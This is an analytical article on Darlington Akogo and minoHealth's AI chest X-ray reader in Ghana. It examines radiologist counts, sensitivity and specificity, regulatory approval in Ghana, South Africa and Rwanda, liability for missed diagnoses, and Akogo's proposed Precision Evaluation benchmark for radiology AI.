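# Darlington Akogo on the regulation, approval and validation of medical AI in Africa

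## Akogo, minoHealth and how medical AI is approved and tested

Darlington Akogo is a Ghanaian machine-learning engineer and entrepreneur. In 2016 he founded minoHealth AI Labs, an Accra company that builds software to read medical images such as chest X-rays. He also leads an international group on standards for AI in radiology and has advised Ghana's government and the African Union on AI policy. Ghana has few radiologists, and software could take over part of their work. Akogo's views on regulation concern who should decide when such software is good enough to use on patients, and on what evidence.

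Akogo traces minoHealth to a long wait at a hospital. In a 2023 interview with Ghana Business News, *Darlington Akogo and MinoHealth transforming healthcare in Ghana with artificial intelligence*, he said he reached a hospital at Akosombo around seven in the morning and saw an ear specialist after noon. (Stanford Social Innovation Review places the hospital in Accra and the visit in 2012.) He first thought of building an appointment system, but then decided that a shortage of clinicians caused the queue. He turned to pneumonia, which radiologists recognise by cloudy patches on an X-ray. He tried to write the rules for that diagnosis by hand but kept needing more, so he switched to deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from many example images.

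Akogo told Ghana Business News that doctors "didn't give us audience because we didn't have credibility", so he turned to publishing research. In an article he wrote for MyJoyOnline, he dates the company's first paper, on AI in nutrition and dietetics, to early 2018. Papers on 3D bioprinting, regenerative medicine, cancer research and immunology followed after the biomedical engineer Xavier Palmer joined. Akogo says health officials began to listen after that, and that partnerships with universities such as Imperial College London further reduced the doubt. Judging by their subjects, though, the early papers gave doctors a reason to take Akogo seriously but little evidence about an X-ray reader.

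The product is a website where a clinician uploads an image and gets a result in under a minute. According to Awumah's report for the Ghana News Agency, *Improved Chest Pre-Diagnosis X-Ray launched by MinoHealth*, the November 2022 version only separated healthy X-rays from diseased ones, while the February 2023 version labels 14 conditions and draws a box around each one it finds. The slides of Akogo's talk, in *Democratizing quality healthcare*, list all 14, including cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and broad labels such as "lung opacity" and "other lesion". The slides open with pneumonia and tuberculosis, but neither is among the 14. Several of the labels describe signs visible on the X-ray, and a doctor still has to work out which disease caused them.

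In February 2023 Akogo spoke of plans to add CT, MRI, mammograms and ultrasound. Stanford Social Innovation Review later described a tool that already handled CT, MRI and mammograms. The show notes for Unlocking Africa's *AI in African Healthcare*, a September 2025 podcast, mention chest conditions, breast cancer and malaria. The company has also moved into language models. Grand Challenges' *Foundation Model for Radiology* describes the plan for a model that writes whole medical reports from images, using scans and matching reports from facilities in Ghana and elsewhere in Africa. In February 2026 CGTN's *Faces of Africa* presented a minoHealth system named Moremi, which it credited with diagnoses and treatment plans in more than 50 countries. That figure measures reach rather than accuracy, and one user per country would be enough to produce it.

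Most of the money has come from outside Ghana. Stanford Social Innovation Review lists the Gates Foundation, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets. Ghana Business News names another funder, Germany's development agency GIZ.

### How many radiologists Ghana has

Akogo's case starts from a shortage of radiologists, but his figures for it do not agree. He gave one count in a proposal to a United Nations standards group, later posted as a paper, *A Standardized Radiograph-Agnostic Framework and Platform For Evaluating AI Radiological Systems* (Akogo, 2020). Another appears in the company's clinical study, *minoHealth.ai* (Akogo, Sarkodie and colleagues, 2022), and more appear in interviews and on slides. The best check on all of them is in *Density and regional distribution of radiologists in a low-income country*. For that study, Sarkodie, Ohene-Botwe and colleagues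 (2023) counted the names on Ghana's medical register and compared them with the records of the radiologists' association.

| Date of the figure | Source | Radiologists in Ghana | People per radiologist, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Akogo, standards proposal | 34 | none |
| November 2022 | Akogo and colleagues | fewer than 80 | none |
| December 2022 | Sarkodie and colleagues, medical register | 93 | about 3 radiologists per million people |
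| February 2023 | Akogo, to Awumah | fewer than 100 | 320,000 |
| 2023 | Akogo, to Ghana Business News | about 100 | none |
| Late 2023 or after | Stanford Social Innovation Review | 93 | 800,000 |
| February 2024 | Akogo, slides | about 34 | 800,000 |

The figures differ partly because the number of radiologists has grown. Ghana had only four before 1999, as the president of the radiologists' association recalled in MyJoyOnline's *Radiologists to converge in Cape Coast for AGM this week*. The figure of 34 looks like an old count, because the reference Akogo attaches to that sentence is a 2015 web page about X-rays in Kenya. The figure was still on his slides in February 2024, more than a year after the register held 93 names.

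Stanford Social Innovation Review's ratio of one radiologist to 800,000 people is wrong. The magazine gives 93 radiologists for 32 million people, which is one for about every 344,000. The ratio roughly fits the older count of 34 radiologists, which would imply a population of about 27 million, compared with 31 million in the 2021 census. Somebody probably updated the number of radiologists but not the ratio.

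The correct ratio has less than half as many people per radiologist as the one Akogo gave, but the shortage is still severe. Sarkodie and colleagues cite a guideline of 100 to 120 radiologists per million people, and Ghana has three. Reaching the bottom of that range would take about 3,100 radiologists. Ghana has three training centres, and doctors can enter the four-year residency only after several years of other hospital work. The country's 93 radiologists are also unevenly distributed. Greater Accra had 54, seven of the 16 regions had none, and the Western Region had one for more than two million people. Outside Greater Accra, the other 39 radiologists had roughly 650,000 people each, which is nearer to Akogo's outdated ratio than to the correct national one.

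This distribution is the best argument for the software, but it also makes the software harder to supervise, because the regions that could benefit most from an automatic reader have no radiologist on site to notice when it is wrong.

### Approval, validation and the measures of accuracy

minoHealth's image reader is an example of *software as a medical device* (SaMD), software that does a medical job by itself, without being part of a physical device. A program that only runs the motor of an X-ray machine would fall outside the term. *Approval* is a regulator's permission to market or use a medical product for a stated purpose. In Ghana the regulator is the Food and Drugs Authority (the Authority), a different body from the US agency with a similar name.

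The stated purpose is the product's *intended use*, meaning the task, users and patients for which a regulator approves it. Small changes in its wording can change the evidence the product needs. Awumah described a tool that gives a general practitioner a preliminary reading while the radiologist's report is on its way. In an early, undated funding application, MIT Solve's *minoHealth*, the company proposed that its systems provide diagnoses in places with no qualified radiologist. Even if the code were identical, these two uses would need different evidence, because a specialist has a chance to catch errors in the first and nobody does in the second.

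Two numbers describe how often such a system errs. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased patients that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients that it clears. As formulas:

- sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)
- specificity = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives)

(Akogo and colleagues print the same formulas in their 2022 study, though by a slip their table gives the wording for specificity beside both.)

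Suppose a clinic X-rays 1,000 people, 100 of whom have an enlarged heart, using software with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each. The software flags 90 of the 100 people with the condition and 90 of the 900 without it, so half of its alarms are false. At a second clinic, where only 10 people in 1,000 have the condition, the same software flags nine of them along with 99 healthy people, so eleven in twelve alarms are false. The software is equally accurate at both clinics, but because fewer patients at the second have the condition, a doctor there who trusted an alarm as much as a doctor at the first would usually be mistaken.

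Akogo told Awumah that if the software finds no disease, "there is no need to further burden the specialist". This saves specialists' scarce time, but it also means that no radiologist would look at the X-rays of the ten patients the software missed. A tool used this way therefore needs very high sensitivity, even if a human reads every X-ray it flags.

A system like this usually gives each image a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a score counts as disease. Lowering the cut-off detects more sick patients but also wrongly flags more healthy ones. Researchers therefore often report the *AUC*, or "area under the curve", which summarises performance across all possible cut-offs. It is the chance that the system scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC makes it easy to compare two systems, but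 clinics run the software at a single cut-off, and a high AUC doesn't show how many sick patients the software misses there.

*Validation* means testing whether a system performs as intended on patients like those it will serve. *External validation*, which is more demanding, uses test data from hospitals or countries that did not supply the training data. In his standards paper, Akogo illustrates the need for external validation with John Zech and colleagues' 2018 study of programs that detect pneumonia. The programs' AUC was 0.93 to 0.94 on new images from the hospitals that had supplied the training data, but 0.75 to 0.89 on images from elsewhere. Akogo also cites a 2019 review that started from 31,587 studies of deep learning in medical imaging. Only 69 reported enough data for the reviewers to calculate accuracy, and only 25 of those 69 had tested on outside data. Both findings are several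 years old, but they explain why a developer in Accra would distrust a good score from a hospital in California. The same doubt applies to a score from Accra once the software has users in 50 countries.

### Why a permit and a good test are different things

In an interview with Ghana Business News, Akogo compared health software with payment software. He said a payment system only has to satisfy the regulator that it can send money, but he had come to understand that health regulators require more because lives are involved. Mistakes by medical software can also take much longer to discover than failed payments, which show up in someone's balance the same day. If software misses a nodule on an X-ray, the mistake may come to light a year later or never, so nobody can judge the software just by watching it run. Someone has to test it on cases whose answers are already known.

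A regulator can still grant a permit based on limited testing, or on testing that covers only part of what the product does. The Authority has certified minoHealth's diagnostic tool, according to GhanaWeb's *Ghanaian tech group develops an AI tool to aid in health diagnosis* (2024), but the company's 2022 study tested only two of the 14 chest conditions. The Authority may have seen other results, so this doesn't prove that it required too little evidence. But a doctor can't learn how often the software misses a collapsed lung just from knowing that it is certified.

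Good test results do not make a system lawful to use. In May 2026 the Ghana Association of Radiologists warned that reports issued by AI systems without authorised oversight have no legal standing (Adams 2026, *AI radiology reports without oversight are illegal*). It argued that reading images is the job of licensed doctors, an objection that would apply however accurate the system was.

Akogo told Awumah that the company keeps improving its system as more data comes in. These updates are a selling point, but they complicate testing and certification because the version a doctor uses may differ from the one that was assessed.

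### Akogo's interest in the rules

Akogo sells a product that these rules would govern. minoHealth is a for-profit company, and Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that it charges $2 a scan after ten free ones. An earlier plan, described in the MIT Solve application, was to charge each health facility $300 a month, with projected revenue of about $40 million a year from half the hospitals in Nigeria.

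He has also helped to write standards for such products. By January 2020 the Focus Group on AI for Health (FG-AI4H), run by the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union and World Health Organization, had taken up his proposal for testing radiology systems, according to Ghana Business News' *Ghanaian AI framework gains acceptance into UNITU, WHO standardisation*. The group's September 2023 radiology document, *FG-AI4H Topic Description Document for the Topic Group on AI for radiology* (Akogo, 2023), lists him as editor, affiliated with minoHealth. The document is informative and not binding, which limits what a seller could gain from drafting it. A biography for DS-I Africa's *Data for Health in Africa Meeting* in August 2025 still listed him as chair of the radiology group, and said he also chaired the African Union's working group on the AI economy.

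Akogo's advice to governments and donors sometimes matches his company's needs. Rowe's *How AI can boost healthcare in lower and middle income countries* summarises a Financial Times article in which Akogo asked for proper regulations and standards for AI. He also urged development agencies to move money from public universities to start-ups, and minoHealth is one.

None of this makes him wrong, and people who build these systems know a good deal about how they fail. But his support for regulation is weaker evidence of impartiality than it may seem, because a company that already holds a certificate can profit from rules its rivals have not yet met. Independent judges are also hard to find, because a regulator in Ghana has fewer than a hundred radiologists to choose from and some have ties to the company. Benjamin Sarkodie, Yaw Mensah and Bashiru Jimah, who worked on the count of the country's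 radiologists, also co-wrote minoHealth's 2022 study.

Akogo has taken three main positions on governing medical AI. He wants governments to regulate it and clinicians to "have the final say" over what it reports, as he put it in August 2024. He wants developers to break down a system's accuracy by place, sex and age, a scheme he named Precision Evaluation. He also wants the evidence for a system to include a test on images of local patients, alongside radiologists who practise in the same region.

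## Approval by Ghana's regulator and the clinician's final say

Akogo's published remarks about regulators are few and short. The fullest compares payment software with health software, and it was published only as a paraphrase in Ghana Business News. According to the article, he "was made to understand" that health regulators have stricter requirements, and he then studied regulation, policy and validation to build something the health system would accept. He was describing an obstacle he had faced as a developer, and the article doesn't record his view on how strict regulators should be.

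VOA's *Tech Report* later introduced a conversation with Akogo in Riyadh about the Global Initiative on AI for Health, which aims to have developers, regulators, health workers and patients discuss how to establish that AI systems are safe and effective. The notes to his 2025 interview with Unlocking Africa mention trust and "ethical responsibility" but no regulator. He was more definite in August 2024, when GhanaWeb quoted him as saying that his company had made clear to clinicians that the final say was theirs. The importance of that rule depends partly on what the Authority had already checked.

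### What the Authority certified

The claim that the Authority certified minoHealth's tool rests on one clause in that GhanaWeb article. The article draws on an interview Akogo gave to VOA, so the claim probably came from the company. The claim includes no registration number, date, risk class or intended use. A slide from Akogo's February 2024 talk is headed "AI for Radiology System Certified By:", which suggests that the company already held some certificate six months earlier, though the heading does not name the certifier.

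An entry in the Authority's product register would settle the matter, and anyone can search the register through the VerifyPermit portal. MedDeviceGuide's *Ghana FDA Medical Device Registry*, a trade website's analysis of an extract from June 2026, counted 267 active medical devices. Software as a medical device is one of the register's categories. At most four of the devices can be Ghanaian, because Ghana is not among the ten leading countries of origin and the tenth has only four. These totals don't show whether minoHealth's tool is one of the active devices. All 267 approvals date from 2024 or later, which MedDeviceGuide attributes to a wave of re-registration when the Authority moved to the new portal. A certificate from 2022 or 2023 might therefore be missing from the active list because the company had not registered again.

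It is also unclear whether the certificate covers what the tool now does. In February 2024, Akogo's slides presented a product that detected 14 chest conditions on X-rays and breast cancer on mammograms. Another slide described a model, still being built, that would interpret images and write reports. By August, GhanaWeb described a revamped tool that could write a medical report, prescribe medicines and recommend treatment. If the certificate on the February slide was the Authority's, it was issued before the report writer was finished. The Authority may have approved the additions later. GhanaWeb may also have mistaken plans for working features, since Stanford Social Innovation Review listed prescriptions and treatment among the company's aims for the next five years.

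### How Ghana regulates medical software

The Authority, also called Ghana FDA, sets out the relevant rules in its *Guideline for Registration of Software as Medical Device* (2017). A company submits a technical file, along with evidence that it controls the quality of its work and has a system for monitoring the product after sale. One evaluator assesses the application, a second reviews the assessment, and a committee grants, rejects or defers registration. A new application normally takes at least six months. Breaking the rules is a crime that carries a fine, 15 to 25 years in prison, or both.

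The Authority sorts software into four categories, from I for the lowest impact to IV for the highest. The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and on whether the software diagnoses or treats, "drives" care by aiding a diagnosis or guiding the next step, or only informs the clinician.

| Patient's condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive care | Inform care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
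| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software that covers several conditions falls into the highest category that any of them requires. One of minoHealth's 14 labels is a collapsed lung, which can be an emergency, so a tool that gives a doctor a preliminary reading before the radiologist's report arrives would probably fall into category II or III. The same tool would fall into category IV if it made the diagnosis. In its examples, the Authority similarly puts software that decides whether a skin lesion is malignant in category IV, and software that takes pictures to supplement a clinician's other information in category III. Its category IV examples also include software that distinguishes types of stroke on a scan. Akogo told VOA his tool could not pick up a stroke on a complex brain MRI.

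A company must apply for a *variation* when it makes a significant change to a registered product, and the guideline counts "any new or extended use" as such a change. The product's category must also be reviewed again if its stated purpose changes. Writing reports and suggesting drugs are new uses on any ordinary reading, so a certificate for an image classifier would not cover them unless the Authority approved the extension.

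Retraining is harder to classify. A change counts as significant if it could reasonably be expected to affect safety, quality or performance, and the continual updates that Akogo described to Awumah are meant to affect performance. An official could require an application for every new version or let most of them through without one. The guideline acknowledges that software changes quickly, but some of its requirements seem written for packaged goods. Applicants must supply product samples, an electronic copy on CD-ROM and a shelf-life specification.

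Critics have focused on what happens after approval. Mensah and colleagues found that the Authority's governing statute does not explicitly empower it to demand transparency about how an AI system reaches its decisions, or explicitly require continuous monitoring of the system's performance in real use. They recommended treating different levels of risk separately and widening the powers to inspect algorithms. The 2017 guideline partly addresses these concerns because it already has risk categories and requires surveillance after sale. But it does not specify how often a company must compare the software's readings with confirmed diagnoses, or how large a fall in accuracy the company must report.

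Money and staff may matter as much as the wording. In *Enforcement Gaps in AI-for-Health Governance*, a student paper comparing Ghana with Kenya, Syed (2025) argued that debts, staff shortages and overlapping mandates leave Ghana unable to enforce its existing rules. Most of the paper's evidence concerns the Data Protection Commission and other digital agencies, so it applies only indirectly to the Authority. The government has kept adding policy. It launched a national AI strategy in April 2026 and ratified revised guidelines on health data and medical records in November, according to Ghana MMA's *Is Ghana ready for an Artificial Intelligence-driven healthcare system* (2026).

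### How South Africa and Rwanda differ

Two other African regulators have written rules with AI in mind. South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, set out its expectations in a notice to industry, *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Rwanda's regulator, the Rwanda FDA, published *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025), which took effect that December.

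| | Ghana, 2017 | South Africa, 2025 | Rwanda, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of each product | Required | Not yet begun; companies need a licence and must list their devices | Required; lasts five years |
| Evidence of accuracy | Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy | Independent test data, results by patient group, performance on local patients | Independent and representative test data, with thresholds fixed in advance |
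| Updates | Variation application for significant changes | Notice to the regulator of significant changes; advice to lock the approved version | Variation application for changes to the algorithm, version or intended use |
| Monitoring after sale | A surveillance system | Continuous checks, such as comparing sampled cases with the true diagnosis | Surveillance, including monitoring of the algorithm's stability |

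South Africa's notice has the most extensive monitoring proposals. SAHPRA suggests that companies also track how often clinicians disregard the software's advice, which would give some indication of whether they use their final say. It also asks for results by sex, age and ethnicity, similar to what Akogo has proposed for a common test. Yet SAHPRA has not begun to register individual devices, nine years after regulations provided for it.

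For devices in its two highest risk classes, SAHPRA also requires proof of approval in Australia, Brazil, Canada, the European Union, Japan or the United States, or prequalification by the World Health Organization. Software that directly influences clinical decisions is usually in one of those classes if its errors could cause significant harm. A Ghanaian certificate would not qualify, so minoHealth would probably have to get approval on another continent before offering its tool in South Africa. The requirement saves a small regulator some work, but it disadvantages developers whose first patients and evidence are African.

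Rwanda's rules would be the most informative for a doctor deciding whether to trust an alarm. Rwanda FDA requires applicants to report a product's *predictive values*, meaning the shares of its alarms and of its all-clears that are right among the patients it is meant for. Applicants must also describe how the product affects clinicians' work, including whether frequent alarms wear clinicians out. minoHealth's 2023 update from separating healthy and diseased X-rays to labelling 14 conditions would clearly have needed a variation under the Rwandan rules.

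Report-writing software is harder to test than a classifier, a problem SAHPRA discusses at length. A tester can count how often a classifier with 14 labels gets each one right, but a generative model can write sentences nobody has tested, and it may write different ones when given the same image twice. SAHPRA therefore expects developers to define a specific medical use and build in limits that keep the model to it. Developers who cannot meet a standard requirement should ask SAHPRA whether their best available evidence is enough. A tool that reads scans, writes reports and prescribes would have to meet these expectations for each job.

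### What the final say covers

Akogo's rule of 2024 is hard to reconcile with his remark to Awumah the year before that a scan without disease need not burden a specialist. In the earlier example of a clinic with 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them from diseased patients, software with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 180 scans and clears the other 820, of which 10 are diseased. If only the flagged scans go to a radiologist, her reading load falls by 82%, but she has the final say on only 180 patients and the software takes her place for the other 820.

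The two statements are compatible if "clinicians" includes the general practitioner who ordered the X-ray. That doctor can still overrule an all-clear, for instance when the patient is plainly short of breath. But a doctor who needs help reading the image has little besides the symptoms to check the software's answer against. GhanaWeb reported in 2024 that clinicians assess all the tool's reports, but did not specify whether they are radiologists. Awumah had also reported that patients could register on the platform through Google or LinkedIn to run X-ray tests. If patients can do this by themselves, there may be no clinician present to question the result.

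A clinic could reduce the risk by having a radiologist audit some of the cleared scans. One in 82 of them comes from a patient with disease, so a random tenth would include one missed patient on average, and none about a third of the time. Over months, such an audit would show whether the software was missing far more patients than expected, but it would find few of the patients missed.

Lowering the cut-off at which the software raises an alarm would catch more patients. Suppose this raised sensitivity to 98% and cut specificity to 60%. The software would then miss two patients instead of ten, but the radiologist would have to read 458 scans instead of 180, or about 35 more for each extra patient found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the disease and on how many hours the radiologist has. Whoever chooses the cut-off makes part of the decision before any clinician sees the scan, and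 Akogo's rule does not specify who should choose it.

The useful question is therefore how much *autonomy* the software has, meaning how far people may act on its output without a clinician's review. In this example, it has very little autonomy over the scans it flags and a great deal over those it clears. A certificate or product label could state the two levels separately.

### The radiologists' warning and the shortage

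The Ghana Association of Radiologists took a stricter position in May 2026. In a communiqué after its annual meeting, Adams reported, its president, Francis Ofei, and its secretary, Cathy Gyamfua Larbi, told diagnostic facilities issuing AI reports without authorised oversight to stop at once or face legal and regulatory consequences. They also asked the authorities to strengthen enforcement, but named no company. If clinicians do assess every minoHealth report, as GhanaWeb wrote, the warning may not apply to the tool's normal use.

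Adams's report of the association's statement cites no statute or court ruling, and radiologists have a professional interest in who may read scans. The communiqué reserves interpretation for "appropriately trained and duly licensed medical practitioners", which could include a general practitioner with some training in chest X-rays or could mean radiologists alone. If it means radiologists alone, the seven regions that had no radiologist in 2022 would have had nobody in the region allowed to interpret a scan.

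The shortage gives defenders of the software a good reply. Suppose the radiologist in the example has time to read only 180 of the 1,000 scans. She will see about 18 of the 100 diseased patients if she picks scans at random, but 90 if she reads the 180 that the software flags. Without the software, she would not have read the scans of most of the ten patients it missed.

The real gain would be smaller than this, because doctors already mark some cases as urgent. A false all-clear can also leave a patient worse off than no reading at all, if the doctor stops looking for the cause because of it. The arithmetic strongly supports using software to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, but it is a weaker argument for removing the other 820 from her list, since she could still read some of them on a quieter day or send them to a colleague elsewhere. In a district where no radiologist will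 ever read them, though, the choice is between the software's reading and the local doctor's best attempt at reading the image.

At a health event in August 2026, a Professor Moore urged Ghana to develop its own AI systems and said the future of AI in healthcare would depend on evidence, equity, governance and responsible human oversight, according to Ghana News Agency's *AI governance, local innovation key to Ghana’s Health Transformation* (2026).

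### Who answers for a missed diagnosis

Ghanaian law does not settle who is liable when software contributes to a wrong diagnosis. In The Ghana Report's *The digital health vacuum*, Valentine Golden Ghanem, a medical scientist studying health law, says the Public Health Act contains nothing on medical decisions made with AI. He believes this leaves responsibility unclear between the clinician, the hospital and the developer. Banyubala (2024) similarly warned in *The Ethics and Regulation of AI and other Advanced Tools in Healthcare* that patients and doctors may be unable to hold AI systems accountable for errors.

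The word "vacuum" overstates the gap. Under the 2017 guideline, whoever applies to register a product is responsible for it and for "all issues relating to the product", including the information that comes with it. The Authority can therefore pursue the company and cancel its registration. A patient could presumably still sue for negligence under the general law, but nobody can predict how a court would divide the blame.

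The ten missed patients show how awkward that could be. The general practitioner relied on an all-clear, and the hospital had decided not to send cleared scans to a radiologist. The developer may have chosen the cut-off. If the product was registered for preliminary readings before a specialist's report, the developer could argue that the hospital had misused it. A patient's lawyer could reply that the company's founder had said publicly that such scans need not burden a specialist.

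Giving clinicians the final say also tends to make them the obvious people to blame. That is fair when they have the time and training to check the software, but much less fair when a clinic bought it because they lack that time or training. As Syed describes it, Ghana's proposed Data Protection Bill of 2025 would entitle people affected by a technology-driven decision to an explanation, a chance to contest it and human oversight. But a patient wrongly given the all-clear would have to discover the error before using those rights.

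## A common test across countries, sexes and ages

A doctor who has the final say still needs to know how often the software is wrong about patients like hers, and a single overall accuracy figure doesn't show this. Akogo therefore designed Precision Evaluation to report results separately by place, sex and age. He described it in the standards proposal mentioned earlier, minoHealth AI Labs' *Radiology* (2020), which he wrote for an FG-AI4H meeting in New Delhi in November 2019.

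### Accuracy lost between hospitals

Akogo's main evidence is a study described earlier, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. Pneumonia detectors did worse on images from unfamiliar hospitals. The AUC figures mean that, given one patient with pneumonia and one without, the programs gave the wrong patient the higher score in 6% or 7% of pairs at familiar hospitals and in 11% to 25% of pairs elsewhere.

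Accuracy can fall for reasons other than differences between patients. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* (2023) reports the same experiments on a public set of X-rays from Guangzhou and a set from a hospital in Hainan. The average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are right, was up to 0.19 lower on the Hainan images, and the F1 for viral pneumonia was up to 0.32 lower. But the Hainan hospital had based its diagnoses on laboratory and clinical evidence as well as X-rays, and the researchers may have retrained the programs there. Part of the gap could therefore exist because the Hainan diagnoses were harder to predict from X-rays alone. A common test would need every hospital to diagnose by the same standard, or it would confuse differences in record-keeping with differences between patients.

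The problem extends beyond X-rays. A group that predicts newborn deaths from birth records found that accuracy fell sharply when programs trained in large cities were used on rural or underrepresented populations, according to a meeting report by the Global Initiative on AI for Health (2025). Programs trained on data from several countries did better than those trained on data from one. Precision Evaluation covers only testing, but developers who see where the score falls also know where to collect more training data.

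### How the test would work

Akogo proposed an online platform that could test software for any kind of medical image. It would work as follows:

1. Hospitals register and upload images, along with each patient's sex and age and the hospital's location.
2. A panel of expert radiologists, with a separate panel for each condition, checks the images and makes sure that they include difficult cases and a range of patients.
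3. A registered developer downloads the images without the diagnoses, plus a spreadsheet with an ID for each image and an empty column headed "Class". The developer runs its software and returns the completed spreadsheet.
4. Other radiologists read the test images without seeing the diagnoses, ideally images from their own part of the world.
5. The platform compares both sets of answers with the correct ones, and reports the software's results beside the radiologists'.

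The results would cover country, region, continent and world, with separate scores for each sex and age group at each level. Akogo thought the comparison with radiologists would also help people decide how much autonomy to give a system.

The geographical results would be more useful to developers than to hospitals. Akogo defined "country" as the country where the developer built the system. minoHealth would see its scores for Ghana, West Africa, Africa and the world, and could judge whether to expand into Togo. But a Californian company would see scores for the United States, and a hospital in Kumasi considering its software would find no score for Ghana. The platform could fix this by letting users choose the country, if it had enough images from there.

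His choice of measures is weaker. Besides the AUC, he proposed accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. If 95 of 100 patients are healthy, a program that labels everyone healthy is 95% accurate and misses every sick patient. The 2023 radiology document that Akogo edited contains a warning about this problem and includes many other measures, such as the share of all-clear results that are right, but its plan for the platform still relies on AUC and accuracy. Calculating an AUC properly also requires a score for each image, and a column headed "Class" could lead people to enter only a yes or no.

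Akogo gave more thought to privacy. Removing the name from an X-ray doesn't make it anonymous if the file still has a date of birth, a sex and a location, because somebody could use a *linkage attack*, searching a public voter list for the one person who matches. To prevent this, developers and test radiologists would get only the images. The platform would also replace dates of birth with ages in years, and could reduce locations to countries. The expert panel would still see these details, so minoHealth AI Labs suggested exploring *differential privacy*, a set of methods that add random noise so that nobody can pick out an individual. However, the platform would weaken these protections by publicly crediting every hospital that contributes. If only one hospital in Ghana took part, anyone could work out where the Ghanaian images came from.

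### How many images it would need

Akogo did not set the number of age bands. Four age bands, two sexes and four areas would make 32 groups, and 20 diseased images per group would mean 640 for each condition. If 1% of X-rays show the condition, hospitals would have to sort through about 64,000 to find them.

The areas overlap, since Ghana is part of West Africa and West Africa is part of Africa. An image of a Ghanaian woman would count in all four areas, so 160 diseased images from Ghana could technically put 20 in every group. The "global" score would then be the same as the Ghanaian score. For each level to add information, the platform would need new images at that level, which brings the total back to 640.

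Even 20 images per group is too few for firm conclusions. If software catches 18 of 20 diseased patients, its sensitivity appears to be 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. Having many groups also makes flukes likely. Even if the software's true sensitivity is 90% in all 32 groups, and the groups share no images, there is about a three-in-four chance that it will miss at least five of the 20 patients in at least one group, which a reader could easily mistake for bias. With 100 images of diseased patients per group, the plausible range for a score of 90% narrows to about 83% to 94%, but the test then needs 3,200 such images per condition.

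Akogo planned for shortages. If a condition had too few images, the platform would report results only for the region or continent and for the world. If a country had too few test radiologists, the platform would use the regional, continental or global average for radiologists instead. He would treat sex and age similarly.

Leaving out a score based on only five images is statistically sound, because such a score is more likely to mislead than to help. But the groups with the fewest images would be left out first, and they are likely to include the patients the scheme is meant to protect. An "African" score could come mostly from two or three countries with large digital archives. The platform would also leave out any age group for which it had no images. It would be better to print "not tested" for that group, because a doctor treating a child needs to know if the software has not been tested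 on children.

### Who filled in the answers

Under Akogo's plan, developers would submit their software's answers but not the software itself. This protects their code, which matters to a small company with little else to sell. But nobody could verify that the software had produced the answers. A developer could pay radiologists to fill in the spreadsheet, or run a larger and slower version than the one it sells. It could also submit repeatedly and keep whatever changes raised its score, until the software worked better on the test images than on images from other patients.

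Akogo planned to start with chest conditions covered by three public American collections, which together hold 696,236 X-rays. Developers commonly train on such collections, so a high score might only mean that the software was trained on the same images. American images also can't provide a score for Ghana or West Africa.

The radiology document includes a stricter method, which Akogo summarised. Britain's NHS AI Lab gathered more than 40,000 images, mostly chest X-rays, from people with and without COVID-19. It tested developers' systems on images the developers had never seen and could not download. Independent assessors prepared the performance criteria, and contracts protected the developers' secrets. The process took 12 to 16 weeks and was free to developers, who could submit the resulting report to the British regulator as evidence.

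This prevents most of the cheating, but someone has to pay for the computers and the assessors. Akogo had suggested a moderate registration fee, possibly with an in-person check by the local office of the World Health Organization (WHO) or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The check would confirm that a company exists, but not which program it used. The document still kept the spreadsheet.

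Even an accurate score on stored images would not show whether patients do better with the software. That requires following them, because a correct alarm helps only if a doctor acts on it and treatment is available, and some patients would have received the right diagnosis anyway.

### The 2023 radiology document

The scheme progressed quickly at first. The Focus Group took it up at a workshop in Berlin in January 2020, and soon afterwards Akogo was due to lead a session in Brasília on testing radiology systems, which would also launch the radiology group, according to Ghana Business News. He planned to put the code in a public repository so institutions anywhere could add to it.

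The radiology document that the Focus Group approved in September 2023 contains Akogo's 2019 proposal almost word for word. The main addition is a trial audit, for which Vasantha Kumar Venugopal supplied 917 cases from Mahajan Imaging in India, 436 with laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 and 481 without it. The group used an auditing platform from the Open Code Initiative, which provides free software for developing and testing health AI.

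The resulting report names the program, COVID-Next, but gives no accuracy score and leaves the fields for risks, weaknesses and generalisability blank. Elsewhere, the document gives an accuracy of 94.76% for COVID-Next, but that comes from a separate experiment on image compression. The images covered one disease in one country, and the report has no breakdown by sex or age. The group had tried out an auditing platform, but Precision Evaluation remained untested.

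Researchers at the University of Brasília compressed image files, as a clinic with a slow internet connection might do before uploading them. They could shrink the files a lot with almost no loss of accuracy, but accuracy dropped markedly below about a tenth of the original size. A common test that gives every developer clean, full-size images would miss this kind of failure, which is most likely in the remote clinics that Akogo wants to reach.

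The best argument for reporting results by group comes from Judy Gichoya of Emory University. She and her colleagues found that AI could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.97, and 0.95 on images from outside hospitals. Radiologists can't do this, and they usually don't know a patient's race when they read a scan. If software got every Black patient wrong, the radiologists checking it would not be able to tell. Giving clinicians the final say therefore offers little protection against such errors, which become visible only when someone tallies results by group. Gichoya's team recommended audits by race, sex and age. Akogo's scheme covers sex and age but not race, and location is a poor substitute for race in a country with a mixed population.

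The document also has a draft checklist for auditors, adapted from a Focus Group questionnaire. Several of its mandatory items would fill gaps in Akogo's test. Developers must state the cut-off they use and can explain its clinical significance. They must also estimate how performance varies with age, sex, race and other illnesses, and say whether anyone has compared the outcomes of patients with and without the software. But where and when the training data were collected is only "preferred" information, though a doctor in Accra would want to know this first about a system from abroad. The checklist sets no pass marks, so developers propose their own acceptable ranges.

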